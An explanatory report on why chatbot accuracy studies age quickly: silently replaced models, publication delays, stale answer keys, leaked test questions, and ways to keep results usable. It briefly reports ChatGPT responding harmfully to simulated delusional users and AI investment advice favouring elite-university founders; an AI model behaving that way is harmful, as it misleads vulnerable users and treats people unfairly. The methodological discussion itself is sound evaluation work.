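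GPT-4.1 was also the only one of the four original models Facchini could still test in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the platform hosting DeepSeek's model had removed it from the service used for the first test.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a larger change after only two months. They studied how ChatGPT responds to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. When they retested ChatGPT-5 through the same API name, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The name, gpt-5-chat-latest, was an alias, so OpenAI could have replaced the model without telling users.

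None of these later studies repeated a set of factual questions. They show that a chatbot's behavior can change while its name stays the same, but not how many points its accuracy typically moves in a year.

### How old the results are on publication

Medical studies can take many months to appear. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on 53 questions in April 2026 and was published on August 24, 125 days after the last possible test date. The table compares this study with six others published in 2026, and covers only OpenAI's models because their changes are the easiest to date.

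| Comparison | Tested | Published | OpenAI model | Delay | ChatGPT's default at publication? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiller's team, health questions | February 2025 | April 2026 | ChatGPT as of February 2025 | 14 months | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues, delusions | August–October 2025 | April 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 6 months | No |
| Suzgun and colleagues, BBC news | February 9–22, 2026 | May 2026 | GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini | 3 months | No |
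| Full Fact, false claims | First five months from February 2026 | August 2026 | GPT-5 | 1–2 months | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, lung cancer | April 1–21, 2026 | August 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4 months | No |
| AJMC, colorectal cancer | Not given | July 2026 | GPT-5.1 | Unknown | No |
| Facchini, investments (last round) | October 18–19, 2026 | November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4.1 | 1 month | No |

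The median of the six known delays is about three and a half months. These studies aren't a random sample, but a delay that long was enough to span a change of default model in spring 2026. Long delays have also occurred in the past. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* tested models from late 2023, appeared in January 2025, and lists the wait for publication as a limitation.

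Some of these models weren't the default even during the test, so faster publication would solve only part of the problem. When Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Thinking in April, ChatGPT's default was GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the fifth day of the 14-day BBC test, although it stayed available through the API. Suzgun and colleagues nevertheless conclude from GPT-5's score that the most widely used chatbot was the least accurate of the leading ones. Their data support that conclusion for GPT-5 with OpenAI's search tool, but not for what most ChatGPT users had by the end of the test.

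### When the reference answers age

Facts can change while the model and the questions stay the same. For example, a reference answer written in 2025 might list Eric Adams as the mayor of New York. In 2026, a chatbot that searches the web will correctly answer Zohran Mamdani and be marked wrong, while a model with older training data will answer Adams and be marked right.

If 2 percent of the facts in a test change each month and the answer key is not updated, a perfectly up-to-date chatbot will score only 78 percent after a year (0.98 to the twelfth power), while one that knows only the old facts could still score 100. An outdated key can therefore rank the wrong chatbot first. This is why SimpleQA was designed around facts that stay the same, and why live tests need a timestamp for each answer.

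Publishing a test also makes it easier, because copies of the questions can end up in training data or search results. Some chatbots gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its articles. Comparing scores on public and private questions can reveal such leaks. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. This comparison provides a baseline for spotting later leaks, but it doesn't show that publishing questions is harmless, because it dates from the launch and leaked questions can take time to reach training data.

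Replacing questions also means that scores on version 1 and version 1.1 aren't comparable, so testers have to run the old models again on the new questions. They can do this only while those models are still available.

### What lasts longer than a ranking

Rankings can change within three months. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 34 points on the prime-number test in March 2023 and trailed it by 25 points in June.

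Absolute scores go out of date almost as quickly. Suzgun and colleagues report that the best systems got about 60 percent on *RealTime QA*, the weekly news quiz, when it began in 2022, and the low 80s by 2024. In their own BBC test, the best models got about 95 percent. The tests differ, but someone who relied on the 2022 figure in 2026 would have badly underestimated the chatbots.

The effect of question format has lasted better. Chatbots did much worse without answer options both in the first year of *RealTime QA* and in the BBC test four years later. The two tests graded written answers differently, so they can't show whether the effect has shrunk. But a multiple-choice score is still likely to be higher than a free-response score on the same questions.

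Model updates change some kinds of error more than others. Failures to find the right source caused most of the errors in both news tests, although the models were years apart. The harder questions used by Hu and colleagues mainly exposed faulty reasoning, so search may not always be the main weakness. Narrow quirks can vanish with the next update, as GPT-3.5's tendency to answer "No" before reasoning did.

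Facchini's results similarly suggest that an effect can keep its direction while its size changes. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the main pitch, across five companies and 13 months, but their advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. The form of the advantage could also change. DeepSeek's older model mostly gave elite founders larger investments, while its successor mostly funded them more often. A researcher who checked only the amounts given to funded startups would have thought the bias had nearly gone.

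If an update makes a chatbot decline to answer factual questions it would previously have guessed at, a retest that counts only wrong answers could show a large improvement even if the chatbot answers no more questions correctly than before.

### Keeping a result usable

The easiest remedy is to record what was tested and when. The review behind the *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* covered 137 early studies, and fewer than 40 percent reported key details such as the date of the queries. The resulting CHART checklist has 12 items and 39 subitems, including the model's version and the dates and locations of the queries. Readers who know the date can check the company's release notes for later changes.

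Jiang and colleagues completed the CHART checklist but hadn't saved the account type, mode settings or exact times. They name GPT-5.4 Thinking but report that they didn't manually turn on any advanced reasoning mode, so the exact setting is unclear. They also name DeepSeek-V3-0324, although DeepSeek had released V3.1 the previous August and its website was probably using a newer version. Researchers can't fully solve this problem unless companies disclose which version an app uses. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, sensibly compares chatbot products with their recorded settings, rather than models alone.

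Testers can request a dated version through an API, but only for as long as the company offers it. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4.1, and Mistral also gave three. Facchini found no company with a notice period of a full year. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy and run it themselves. Replicate, a hosting service, also labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version is exactly the same. However, most people use commercial chatbots, for which Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent.

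Saving every reply is easy and lets later researchers grade it again with a corrected answer or a better grader. Each saved reply should include the model name that the API returned. Facchini's software didn't save the name in 2025, and a year later OpenAI's usage records no longer went back far enough to confirm which model had answered. Saved replies can't show how the current chatbot would answer, though.

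To find out how an updated model performs, somebody has to run the test again. Automated tests are quick to repeat. One of Facchini's runs of 5,400 requests to Claude took just over an hour. Expert ratings are much slower. In the lung cancer study, five raters scored each of the 265 replies on several scales, so every repeat would require 1,325 assessments.

Facchini recommends retesting when the model changes instead of once a year. That works for announced updates but misses unannounced ones. A practical compromise would be to ask a small set of questions every week, some of them twice on the same day to measure random variation, and repeat the full test when the weekly answers change by more than the same-day ones. Private questions would work best, although outsiders couldn't check the answers.

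Frequent retesting can also violate companies' terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking, although it scored well in their study for how openly it documents its models.
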